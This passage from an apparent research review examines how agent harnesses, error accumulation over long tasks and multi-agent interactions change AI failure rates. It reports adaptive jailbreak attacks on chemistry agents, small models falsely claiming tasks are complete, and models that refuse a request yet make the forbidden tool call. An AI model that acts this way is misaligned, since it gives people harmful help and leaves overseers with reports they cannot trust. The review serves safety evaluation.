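Formatting affects comparisons of models even when no agent is involved. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) uses "harness" to mean the settings of an ordinary test, such as whether the answer letters are in parentheses. Across 26 combinations of settings, four of the 12 models came first at least once. A failure rate measured in chat therefore depends on format too, and the difference between it and an agent's failure rate is meaningful only if the formats match.

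### Harmful requests to scientific agents

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) used only open-ended requests in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, which avoided the problem of answer options. They gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first on their own and then inside five harnesses built for chemistry and biology. The same judges scored both conditions.

When the researchers made the requests directly, the harness's effect ranged from nothing to a near-total loss of safety. GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to 2% of requests without a harness, 2% in STELLA, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. DrugAgent made no difference to GPT-6-Luna. A request counted as a failure if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer, so these rates are higher than single-attempt rates.

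Lee and colleagues also used an adaptive attack, which adjusts to the model's earlier replies. Adding the published changes to the rates for the models alone gives the percentage of requests on which it succeeded:

| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| CACTUS | 36 | 60 | 66 | 24 |
| ChemToolAgent | 76 | 60 | 42 | 26 |
| Biomni | 76 | 56 | 50 | 28 |
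| STELLA | 62 | 54 | 50 | 30 |
| DrugAgent | 58 | 38 | 28 | 8 |

Every harness raised the attack's success rate against GPT-5.5, from 2% to between 38% and 60%. Yet one of them, CACTUS, protected GPT-5.2. How the harnesses rank on safety also depends on the kind of request. DrugAgent was the worst for direct requests, but for the three later models it raised the attack's success rate less than any other harness did.

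The experiment is small. The 2% for GPT-5.5 alone is one request out of 50, and Lee and colleagues ran the attack only once for each combination. But a rise from one request to as many as 30 is too large to be due to chance. A bigger worry is that all the judges were instances of GPT-5.5, so no chemist checked whether the answers would have worked.

A harmful answer requires ability as well as willingness. Some of these harnesses make the model better at science. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 62% alone and 70% in Biomni. A harness could therefore raise the rate of harmful answers by improving those the model was already willing to give, or lower it by failing partway through a task. But ability is unlikely to explain most of the change in GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2, an earlier model, gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests under the same attack without any harness,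 so answering them doesn't seem to require much specialist help.

### Keeping the harness and changing the safety training

The reverse experiment keeps the harness and changes the model. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compares four models with versions that other people had altered to refuse less. All of them worked on the same 30 authorised security tasks, in the same harness and in an isolated environment.

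| Model | Success, original | Success, less restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The Gemma versions differ in more than their willingness to do security work, although their rows look as if safety training had stopped the agent from doing legitimate work. Neither version of the 31B model refused anything in these runs, and both less restricted Gemma models also did much better on ordinary coding tasks. The altered Llama failed in 124 of its 150 runs because it didn't use the tools correctly, compared with 35 for the original.

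Substitution tests in general have this weakness. Changing only the safety training would require two otherwise identical models, and an altered copy from the internet may differ in many other ways.

The harness still affected the results. David and Gervais repeated part of the comparison with a stricter version of the harness that did not correct malformed tool calls. On those tasks, the less restricted Gemma 31B succeeded in 5 of 50 runs with the strict version and 10 of 50 with the forgiving one. The original model never succeeded with either. The estimated effect of changing the model was 10 percentage points with the strict version and 20 with the forgiving one.

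### Harnesses and task success

Most comparisons of harnesses measure whether agents finish their tasks, which is easier to score than safety. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. Starace (2026) found some large differences in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, which tested five models in three harnesses on questions that require browsing and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a ReAct loop and 84% in a harness with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles. These figures exclude runs interrupted by a technical error on the provider's side, and counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The equivalent gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points.

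Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their harness. The prediction failed on the harder questions, where Opus gained more than Anthropic's two smaller models. A better model will not necessarily make the harness less important.

Changing the harness can also change how models rank. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In the OpenHands harness, Claude Opus 5 completed 36 of 63 difficult command-line tasks and GPT-6 Astra completed 31. In PI, a much simpler harness, Claude completed 19 and GPT completed 38.

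Li and colleagues counted only one run of each task, so some of this may be luck. If we treat the tasks as independent trials, Claude's lead of five tasks in OpenHands is smaller than one standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, so Claude may not really be the better model there. But the gap between the two models shifts by 38 percentage points from one harness to the other, which is about three standard errors. Even allowing for these being the two most contrasting harnesses of the four, the results are fairly strong evidence that the harness affects the models differently, but only weak evidence that their true order reverses.

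In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran agents with nothing changed to see how much results vary by luck. They tested seven models in three widely used coding harnesses. On 45 hard programming tasks, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same harness changed the same share. On a larger set of tasks, two of the harnesses, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) found a similar result when it compared a general harness with one built for accountants. Of eight models, only Grok 4.5 had a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

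These results are consistent with the large effects found elsewhere. Liu and Han also found exceptions, all in particular pairs of model and harness. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the OpenCode harness completed 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of its two runs, while mini-SWE-agent completed 21 and 20. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses, apparently because it doesn't let the model continue an answer that has hit the length limit.

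Li and colleagues describe a similar mismatch. Kimi K3 tends to issue tool calls that lack a required part. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failures, and it stopped 48 of Kimi's runs for repeating one such call. In one of these runs, Kimi had finished its design but kept sending the same faulty edit until OpenHands ended the run, with no code written. The same design passed in two other harnesses. The faulty calls and the stopping rule are each fairly harmless alone, since a model that corrects its calls never triggers the rule, and Kimi has time to recover if the harness lets it continue.

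Whether the model or the harness affects scores more depends partly on which models and harnesses a study includes. Liu and Han cite a benchmark on which scores varied by 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness, but by only 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model. This doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues' claim, which is about models of similar ability. Adding a very weak model to any study would make models look more important, and adding a badly built harness would make harnesses look more important.

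### Which part of the harness?

A harness bundles instructions, tools, output formats and stopping rules, so comparing two whole harnesses can't show which part made the difference. Starace's comparison has this problem because the ReAct loop came with different tools from the other two harnesses. Gringras attributes the effects only to each harness as built, including its internal prompts. Lee and colleagues say they don't know which parts of their harnesses weakened the models' refusals.

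This seriously limits what the results can explain, but they still have uses. A laboratory that installs Biomni gets all its parts together, so it needs to know their combined effect. The comparison also supports the claim that this harness amplifies a failure in this model, but not that tools or memory do so in general. Testing the general claim would require changing one part at a time.

Some experiments have varied one part of the harness and changed little else. One restored the answer options in map-reduce, although it also added an instruction to consider them. In another, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and varied only how strongly the instructions told the model to look for bias. The wording, rather than the extra calls, lowered accuracy on the bias questions. Calls with minimal instructions changed accuracy by less than 4 points, while the most forceful instructions lowered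 it in all six models, by between 2 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. Most of the loss came from questions whose passage did contain the answer, because models told to be careful about bias more often replied that the answer couldn't be determined.

In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) isolated a part of the harness that prevents failures. Small models often report a task as finished when the file they were supposed to write doesn't exist. The Mingbird harness, built for such models, checks the files and rejects false claims of completion. Switching off five of its six interventions at that stage lowered the average score by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246). Telling the model in the prompt to do the checking itself did not make up for the loss.

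In a comparison of complete harnesses, the smallest model tested scored 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of three alternatives. The completion checks may account for some of this much larger gap, but we can't calculate how much, because the two experiments used different tasks and different versions of Mingbird.

The effect of a single part of a harness can depend on the model as much as the effect of a whole harness does. Restoring the options helped Opus a great deal but didn't help Llama.

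### Failure rates describe pairs

A failure rate therefore describes a model in a particular harness, on particular tasks, scored in a particular way. GPT-5.5 alone gives harmful answers to 2% of these requests under attack, but that figure is badly wrong for the same model in CACTUS.

CACTUS lowers one model's failure rate and raises another's, so the interaction remains whatever scale is used, unlike in the earlier invented example. An average of the two effects would not describe either model.

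The labels "inherited" and "amplified" have the same limitation. All four GPT models gave some harmful answers without a harness, so the failure is inherited in each case. CACTUS amplifies it in GPT-5.5 but not in GPT-5.2. If a catalogue listed harmful compliance as amplified in agents without qualification, it would be wrong about GPT-5.2 in CACTUS.

Calling a failure "inherited" also requires a stated baseline. The baseline could be how the model fails on multiple-choice questions, in free answers, or under persistent attack in chat. GPT-5.5 seemed almost immune to the attack in chat, so someone who tested only a few requests could easily have seen no failures and called the failure specific to agents when it was only rare outside them. The comparison should use the same requests, answer format and scoring in both conditions, and repeat each condition to show how much the rates vary by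 chance.

Testing the model alone can even mislead a buyer about whether a new model will make an attack more or less likely to succeed. A laboratory that relied on tests of the models alone would expect the attack's success rate to fall from 56% to 2% when it replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5. If the laboratory used CACTUS, the rate would rise from 36% to 60%.

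## Errors that build up over long tasks

A harness also determines how many steps a model takes before anyone checks the result. An agent that gets almost every step right can still fail most of its long tasks. These failures are hard to classify because, if the tools work properly, every wrong step comes from the model, but a slip that would hardly matter in a single answer can ruin a task that depends on a hundred other steps.

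### Success over many steps

Suppose an agent copies 100 customer records into a new database, one per step, and the job succeeds only if every record is right. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of getting all *n* steps right is

*P*(success) = *p*ⁿ

An agent that is right 99% of the time completes 37% of such jobs, and one that is right 99.9% of the time completes 90%. Solving for *n* gives the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*:

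*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to about 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that an improvement that looks negligible on a test of single steps can therefore make an agent reliable over much longer tasks.

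The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk, that errors are independent, and that the agent never repairs one. Real errors tend to cluster. Suppose half of the jobs have clean records and the agent makes no mistakes on them, but it gets 2% of the records wrong in the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 57% of jobs instead of 37%, because the errors fall on fewer jobs.

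Checking can make a larger difference. Suppose a check after each step catches a share *c* of the errors, which the agent then undoes and corrects, but also leads it to spoil a share *f* of the steps that were right. The error rate per step becomes

(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) + *pf*

For an agent that is right 99% of the time, this gives:

| Errors caught | Correct steps spoiled | Success over 100 steps |
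|---|---|---|
| None | None | 37% |
| 50% | None | 61% |
| 90% | None | 90% |
| 90% | 1% | 33% |

The last row is worse than having no check, because for every wrong step the agent could fix, there are 99 correct ones it could spoil. Something similar happens in practice. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that agents trained with a longer horizon were better at tasks that required recovery but worse at some easy ones. On a web-scraping task, they often wrote a working script, then broke it while trying to fix a minor formatting issue.

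Models are also poor at finding their own mistakes without outside help. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison in which the strongest of three models corrected only 16.7% of its errors unaided. At that rate, our agent's success over 100 steps would rise only from 37% to 43%, even if it never changed a correct step to a wrong one. The models in that comparison are old, but checks that use outside evidence are still safer. For example, Wang and Huang's harness checks whether the promised file exists instead of asking the model whether it wrote one.

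To recover from an error, an agent must also be able to undo the step. It can correct a record it has just copied, but it cannot unsend an email, so actions like that have to be checked beforehand.

### Do errors lead to more errors?

A longer chain of steps gives a model more opportunities to make the same kind of mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes also make later ones more likely. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge.

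All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers also scored each turn separately, by whether the model had correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This per-turn accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

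Accuracy could have fallen just because the conversation was getting longer. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length did matter. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Much larger models, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history but still got worse when the history contained errors.

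Self-conditioning doesn't affect the formula for success over *n* steps, because if one error is enough to fail the task, later errors make no difference. Suppose the agent's error rate is 1% until its first mistake and 5% after that. It still completes 37% of its 100-record jobs without an error, but the average number of errors per job rises from 1 to about 2.5. Self-conditioning therefore matters most in tasks that can tolerate a few mistakes or that allow time to recover from them.

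The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals was less effective. Gemma models improved at first, but the checking soon filled their context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The Qwen3 models made new arithmetic errors while checking.

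The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' annotations of failed agent runs and judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to try, and these transcripts can't rule that out.

A more recent experiment shows that error rates can rise for other reasons. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, a 400-step ledger task. At each step the model had to process a record, keep count, and flag any record it had seen before. It never miscounted in 8,000 steps, and its errors in processing the current record showed no clear rise. But the rate at which it made its first error in flagging repeats rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1%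 after it. Since this rate includes only the first such error in each run, earlier errors of the same kind can't explain the rise. Many of the late errors involved records from at least 150 steps earlier, or new records that the model wrongly flagged as repeats.

Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's own answers. In all 20 runs, the model carried on counting from the wrong number. This differs from self-conditioning because the model made no new mistakes. It added one correctly each time, so all of those later steps would have counted as right under Sinha and colleagues' scoring by turn. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

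The harness can also cause such errors. Inserting irrelevant text before each step made the model lose count in all 20 runs, and so did inserting a list meant to help it, which showed the records it had already seen. An attacker can exploit the same dependence on earlier text, as in Microsoft's category of session context contamination.

Serval's main results come from one small model, so they don't show how larger models behave. They also don't test the finding that reasoning prevents self-conditioning.

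### What time horizons can show

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has collected data on much longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, with length measured by the time a person needs rather than how long the agent runs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its estimated success rate is 50%. Its 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

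Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work would explain these data fairly well. This is the formula for independent steps again, with minutes instead of steps, and it fixes the ratio of the two horizons:

80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizons were 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That is a ratio of about 0.09. If its error rate had been constant, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes.

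Some of this gap may be due to measurement. METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for the longer horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ratio would be only 0.25 even at the lower end, although the 27-minute figure is uncertain too. METR also fits a single two-parameter curve to all the results, so a model that improves on very long tasks can appear to get worse on short ones.

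METR (2026) later revised its tasks and put Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), a reply from METR's side gives an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, apparently for the same model, which would make the ratio of the two horizons 0.13. METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, but a correction of that size would not bring the ratio near 0.32.

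If earlier errors made later ones more likely, the ratio would be higher, not lower. When an agent's risk of failure rises during a task, its success rate stays high for a while and then drops quickly, which brings the two horizons closer together. A low ratio means that the success rate drops early and then declines slowly, as if the agent became more reliable the longer it worked.

Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose a third of tasks are hard for the agent and have a half-life of 24 minutes, so its chance of success on them halves with every 24 minutes of human work. The other two thirds have a half-life of 12 hours. The error rate within each task is constant, so the agent doesn't get better or worse as it works. But across all tasks, its 80% horizon is about 27 minutes and its 50% horizon is just under five hours, almost exactly the figures for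 Opus 4.5. Success drops quickly at first because of the hard tasks, then declines slowly.

Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Hamilton (2026) then fitted curves that allow the risk to change with task length and found that it fell for every model and fell even faster for people. Ord found this convincing and withdrew the constant-risk hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). But Hamilton's curves combine tasks of different difficulty, so they can't show that the risk falls within a task.

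Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that when the ratio of the horizons is below a quarter, the kind of curve METR uses could result from a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, depending on how much the tasks differ. Measuring the curve more precisely would not show which.

Running each task more than once can help, though. If the risk of failure is constant over time, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. In Zhao's main analysis of METR's original tasks, the median frontier model was about as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task 1.3 times as long. Repeated runs of a task thus tend to have the same outcome, which suggests that tasks differ a lot. After allowing for those differences, Zhao finds that success on a given kind of task falls faster with length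 than it would under a constant risk.

This was statistically significant for all five frontier models on the original tasks when Zhao compared only runs started at different times. On the revised tasks, it was significant for three of the five models with enough data. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, it was significant for none of ten. This matters because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest revised tasks and estimated the rest.

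Even if the result holds, it doesn't establish that errors cause more errors. The difficulty of tasks for agents may simply grow faster than the time people need to do them. Zhao says in a preprint that METR's data can't separate these explanations, because no task appears at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues' experiment used an artificial task, but it is better evidence for self-conditioning because they varied the errors while keeping the length the same.

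### Classifying the parts

The error at each step is inherited from the underlying model. A tester can show the model one customer record in chat and measure how often it copies the record wrongly, without connecting it to a database or running it in a loop.

The accumulation of errors amplifies that failure, although this depends on what one counts. The agent in the example copies 1% of records wrongly whether a job has one record or a hundred, but the chance that a job contains at least one error rises from 1% to 63%. Someone who depends on the finished database should use the chance of an error per job, and a catalogue that calls the failure amplified should say that it uses this measure.

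Errors can accumulate without a loop. Sinha and colleagues also asked models to add up many numbers in a single reply. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If errors were independent and never corrected, those results would correspond to about one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Running a model as an agent makes such long chains common and often removes the person who would have checked the work between steps. *LLM agents security duality* lists long-horizon error amplification as a separate category of agent risk, but also describes it as worsening weaknesses in the model's reasoning and decisions. That description fits an amplified failure better than an agent-specific one.

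Self-conditioning, in which a model's past errors make further errors more likely, is a trait of the model that shows up in long tasks. In a removal test, replacing the wrong answers in the history with correct ones restored much of the lost accuracy. Switching to a model that reasons before it answers, a substitution test, removed the effect in Qwen3. The experiment used no tools, lasting memory or permissions, so the effect could also occur when someone asks a chatbot a long series of related questions.

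The fix can still be made in the harness. Keeping only the most recent turns in the model's context reduced self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' task, where the model needed only the latest total from its history. This would not suit an agent that needs an instruction from fifty steps ago, because the instruction would be dropped. For something as simple as a count, ordinary code can keep the number and give it to the model at each step.

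## Failures that arise between agents

A task shared by several agents can fail even when each agent does what its designer intended. This is the strongest candidate for an agent-specific failure, because a tester who examined each agent alone would find nothing wrong.

### Failures without a failed component

Safety engineers knew about such failures long before language models. Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in aerospace and other complex systems, argues that interactions between components can cause accidents even when no component is broken. Making each part more reliable therefore doesn't guarantee a safe system. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) applies the same idea to AI and concludes that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system.

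Suppose a company has one agent that places orders and another that manages the budget. The purchasing agent has instructions to order nothing until the budget agent confirms that it has set the money aside. The budget agent has instructions to set nothing aside until the purchasing agent confirms an order, because reserved money once sat unused for months. When someone requests new laptops, each agent asks the other for confirmation and both wait, which computer scientists call a deadlock.

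Each rule is sensible, and each agent would work well with a partner that had no such rule. The fault is in the combination, which neither designer saw. Dropping either rule would end the deadlock. Giving both rules to a single agent would not resolve the conflict, but that agent could read both and report that they are incompatible. A more capable model might also notice that the same two messages keep repeating and ask a person for help, but it would be compensating for a defect in the design.

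Whether the two agents failed depends on what we expect of them. If an agent's job is only to follow its rule, neither failed, but if its job includes noticing that work has stalled, both did, since a competent clerk would have picked up the phone. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what a system is for, which supports saying that both failed. The more judgement designers expect of each agent, the fewer failures will count as having no failed component.

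In real cases, an individual agent has usually made a mistake too. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in a system with separate agents for planning and carrying out work. The executor found the right answer, but the replanner, which decides whether the work is finished, kept rejecting it until time ran out. The replanner was wrong, but its mistake used up the whole run only because the system set no limit on how often it could reject the same answer.

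### How the best-known catalogue was built

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri and colleagues started from logs of what agents had done, whereas Microsoft's first taxonomy was largely forward-looking. Six experts read 150 logs from five open-source frameworks for building teams of agents. Without a preset list of categories, they named the failures they saw, compared them across systems, and continued until they found no new kinds in further logs.

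Three annotators then independently labelled five logs, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times, and their average Cohen's kappa in the final rounds was 0.88. That is high, but it comes from at most 15 logs, and the annotators had just rewritten the definitions together. A later check on frameworks not used to develop the taxonomy gave a kappa of 0.79, which is better evidence because the definitions were fixed by then.

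OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full set of 1,642 logs from seven frameworks. It found 77% of the failures that human annotators had labelled, and 83% of the failures it reported matched the human labels. Its accuracy was higher, at 94%, mainly because most failure modes are absent from most logs, and each absence that o1 marks correctly counts towards accuracy.

The table lists the 14 modes in plainer words. The shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all recorded failures, not of runs. The last column is a judgement based on the definitions.

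| Group | Failure mode | Share | Smallest set-up in which it can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignores the task's requirements | 11.8% | Chat |
| | Steps outside its role | 1.5% | Chat |
| | Repeats finished steps | 15.7% | One agent |
| | Loses recent history | 2.8% | Chat |
| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% | One agent |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | Chat |
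| | Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Chat |
| | Drifts from the task | 7.4% | Chat |
| | Withholds information from another agent | 0.9% | Several agents |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Several agents |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | One agent |
| Verification | Stops too early | 6.2% | One agent |
| | Checks too little | 8.2% | One agent |
| | Checks wrongly | 9.1% | Chat |

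Only two of the 14 failure modes require a second agent, and together they account for less than 3% of recorded failures. Even in the group named after misalignment between agents, the most common mode is a mismatch between one agent's reasoning and its own actions. The models that refused a request but made the forbidden tool call anyway were working alone, and they would fit this description.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that MAST's failure modes can occur without a team of agents. The paper uses MAST to describe the failures of ReAct agents, each a single model in a loop. These agents abandoned their plans and repeated tool calls.

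A failure that could happen to a single agent may still be caused by how agents interact. For example, an agent may repeat a step because another agent's report was unclear. Cemri and colleagues point out that missing information can look the same in a log whether one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the system lost it. To find out how many of the repeated steps were caused by agents working together, someone would have to run the same tasks with one agent and with several.

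The case for calling failures new is stronger when they arise between agents that serve different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares MAST with its own list of failures between such agents, where each agent has private information. It calls some of these failures "native" because they have no equivalent in MAST. The native failures require separate principals (the people or organisations the agents act for), private information, or a physical sandbox.

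Whether other modes count as failures depends on whether the agents have the same principal. If two agents work on the same team, one that keeps a seller's lowest acceptable price from the other is withholding information. But if one negotiates for the buyer and the other for the seller, the seller's agent serves its principal by keeping that price secret, and revealing it would be the failure. Someone reading the transcript therefore needs to know whom each agent works for to judge whether it failed.

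The same paper claims that agents repeat steps only when they share a process, and not when each agent keeps its own context. This can only be true of repetition caused by sharing, because agents working alone also repeat themselves. Kimi K3, for instance, sent OpenHands the same faulty call until the harness stopped it.

### Would better models be enough?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better base models won't be enough to fix all the failures in MAST. They argue that an organisation of capable people can still fail badly if its structure is flawed. To support this, they changed the instructions or the structure of two systems while keeping the model the same.

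One system, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. Its clearer instructions allowed only the senior agent in a conversation to end it, and specified which edge cases the checking agents should look for. In its new structure, agents revised the work until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied all the reviews. The other system, built with the AG2 framework, solves mathematics problems. Its clearer instructions added a section on checking the answer, and its new structure replaced two agents with a solver, a coder and a verifier.

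| Set-up | ChatDev, 32 programs | ChatDev, HumanEval | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% | 84.8% | 84.3% |
| Clearer instructions | 34.4% | 90.3% | 89.8% | 89.0% |
| New structure | 40.6% | 91.5% | 85.5% | 88.8% |

The largest gain was 15.6 points, with ChatDev completing 13 programs instead of 8. Even if the new structure completed the same 8 programs and five more, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Liu and Han also found that some outcomes change on a rerun alone, which is another reason for caution.

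The mathematics results are more reliable because they come from 200 problems and six repetitions. Clearer instructions raised the score by about 5 points with either model. The new structure helped GPT-4o by a similar amount, but its effect on GPT-4 was too small to distinguish from chance. So the benefit of a new structure can depend on the model.

These trials show that better design can help with the same model, but they don't show what a better model would do. Cemri and colleagues' comparison of two open-weight models in two frameworks is more useful for judging the effect of the model. MetaGPT also imitates a software company but organises the work as an assembly line. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 in which each failure occurred.

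| Failure | Qwen in ChatDev | Qwen in MetaGPT | CodeLlama in ChatDev | CodeLlama in MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats finished steps | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Doesn't recognise when to stop | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Drifts from the task | 9 | 0 | 76 | 57 |
| Ignores another agent's input | 2 | 12 | 42 | 40 |
| Checks too little | 16 | 51 | 67 | 55 |
| Total for all 14 modes | 293 | 213 | 801 | 580 |

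Replacing CodeLlama with Qwen cut the total by 63% in both frameworks, while replacing ChatDev with MetaGPT cut it by only 27 to 28% with either model. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the choice of framework here, but the two models differed greatly in size (7 billion parameters for this CodeLlama and 32 billion for Qwen).

The results for individual failure modes support the conjecture more. In ChatDev, agents failed to recognise when to stop in at least 94 of 100 runs with either model. In MetaGPT, switching to the better model reduced that failure from 76 runs to 3. How much a better model reduces a failure can thus depend on the system's structure. With Qwen, however, MetaGPT checked too little about three times as often as ChatDev did.

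Both models are old, as are GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced many of the other logs. The conjecture is about better models, so the obvious test would be to run the same tasks in the same frameworks with current models.

Different models may also call for different structures. Ma and colleagues tested six small models in three architectures on questions with known answers. When the models failed, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite tended to give incomplete answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing, and GPT-4o mini gave confident but factually wrong answers. The next agent can detect an empty answer more easily than a wrong one, so a check designed for one model's failures may stop working when the model changes. About 75% of the failures were silent, meaning the system finished normally and returned something plausible but unusable.

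Jha and colleagues tried a more radical redesign for agents that trace faults in computer systems to their source. Ordinary code selects the next component to examine, keeps the records and ends the investigation. The model's only task is to assess the evidence about one component at a time. If a later finding changes that assessment, the code has the model reassess the neighbouring components.

They wanted agents that succeed consistently, because acting on a wrong diagnosis can cause further damage. As a ReAct agent, Gemini 3 Flash found the source in at least one of several runs for 89% of the problems, but in a majority of runs for only 74%. On a measure of being right in most runs, the redesigned system scored seven times as high as the ReAct agents on average. The redesign also changed what evidence the model saw and how it revised its conclusions, so the gain can't all be attributed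 to the controller. Still, better design produced a large gain without using several agents.

### How a group loses the right answer

A team can also do worse because its members listen to each other too much. Suppose three agents each answer a question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right in

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

of cases. If two of the agents simply adopt the answer of whichever agent speaks first, the group is right only 70% of the time. The agents know as much as before, but the group has lost the benefit of having three of them.

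Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 debates in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds and ended with a wrong answer. They found that the agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of these debates. A high rate is expected, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer hasn't recovered from its errors.

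When they compared the failed debates with 500 successful ones, they found errors of reasoning in 35% of each group. Agents agreed too early in 20% of the successful debates and 71% of the failed ones, and stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 8% and 60%, respectively. The model that labelled the debates wasn't given their outcomes, but a group sticking to a wrong framing strongly suggests that the debate failed. Problems of agreement became more common in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers.

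Pitre and colleagues also used the same questions to compare designs that differed in one respect. Letting agents look up documents reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference, and neither did assigning explicit roles. Groups with a hierarchy switched back and forth between answers less often but didn't fail less often overall.

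These results may not conflict with ChatDev's gain from clearer roles. That gain was three programs out of 32, and the new instructions also changed who could end a conversation and what the checkers looked for. Dividing the work may also be more useful for building a program than for debating a question.

MAST doesn't describe these group failures very precisely. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match three of its own cases to MAST. In one, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view, which the paper classifies as communication breakdown. In another, the agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates, which didn't fit any single MAST mode.

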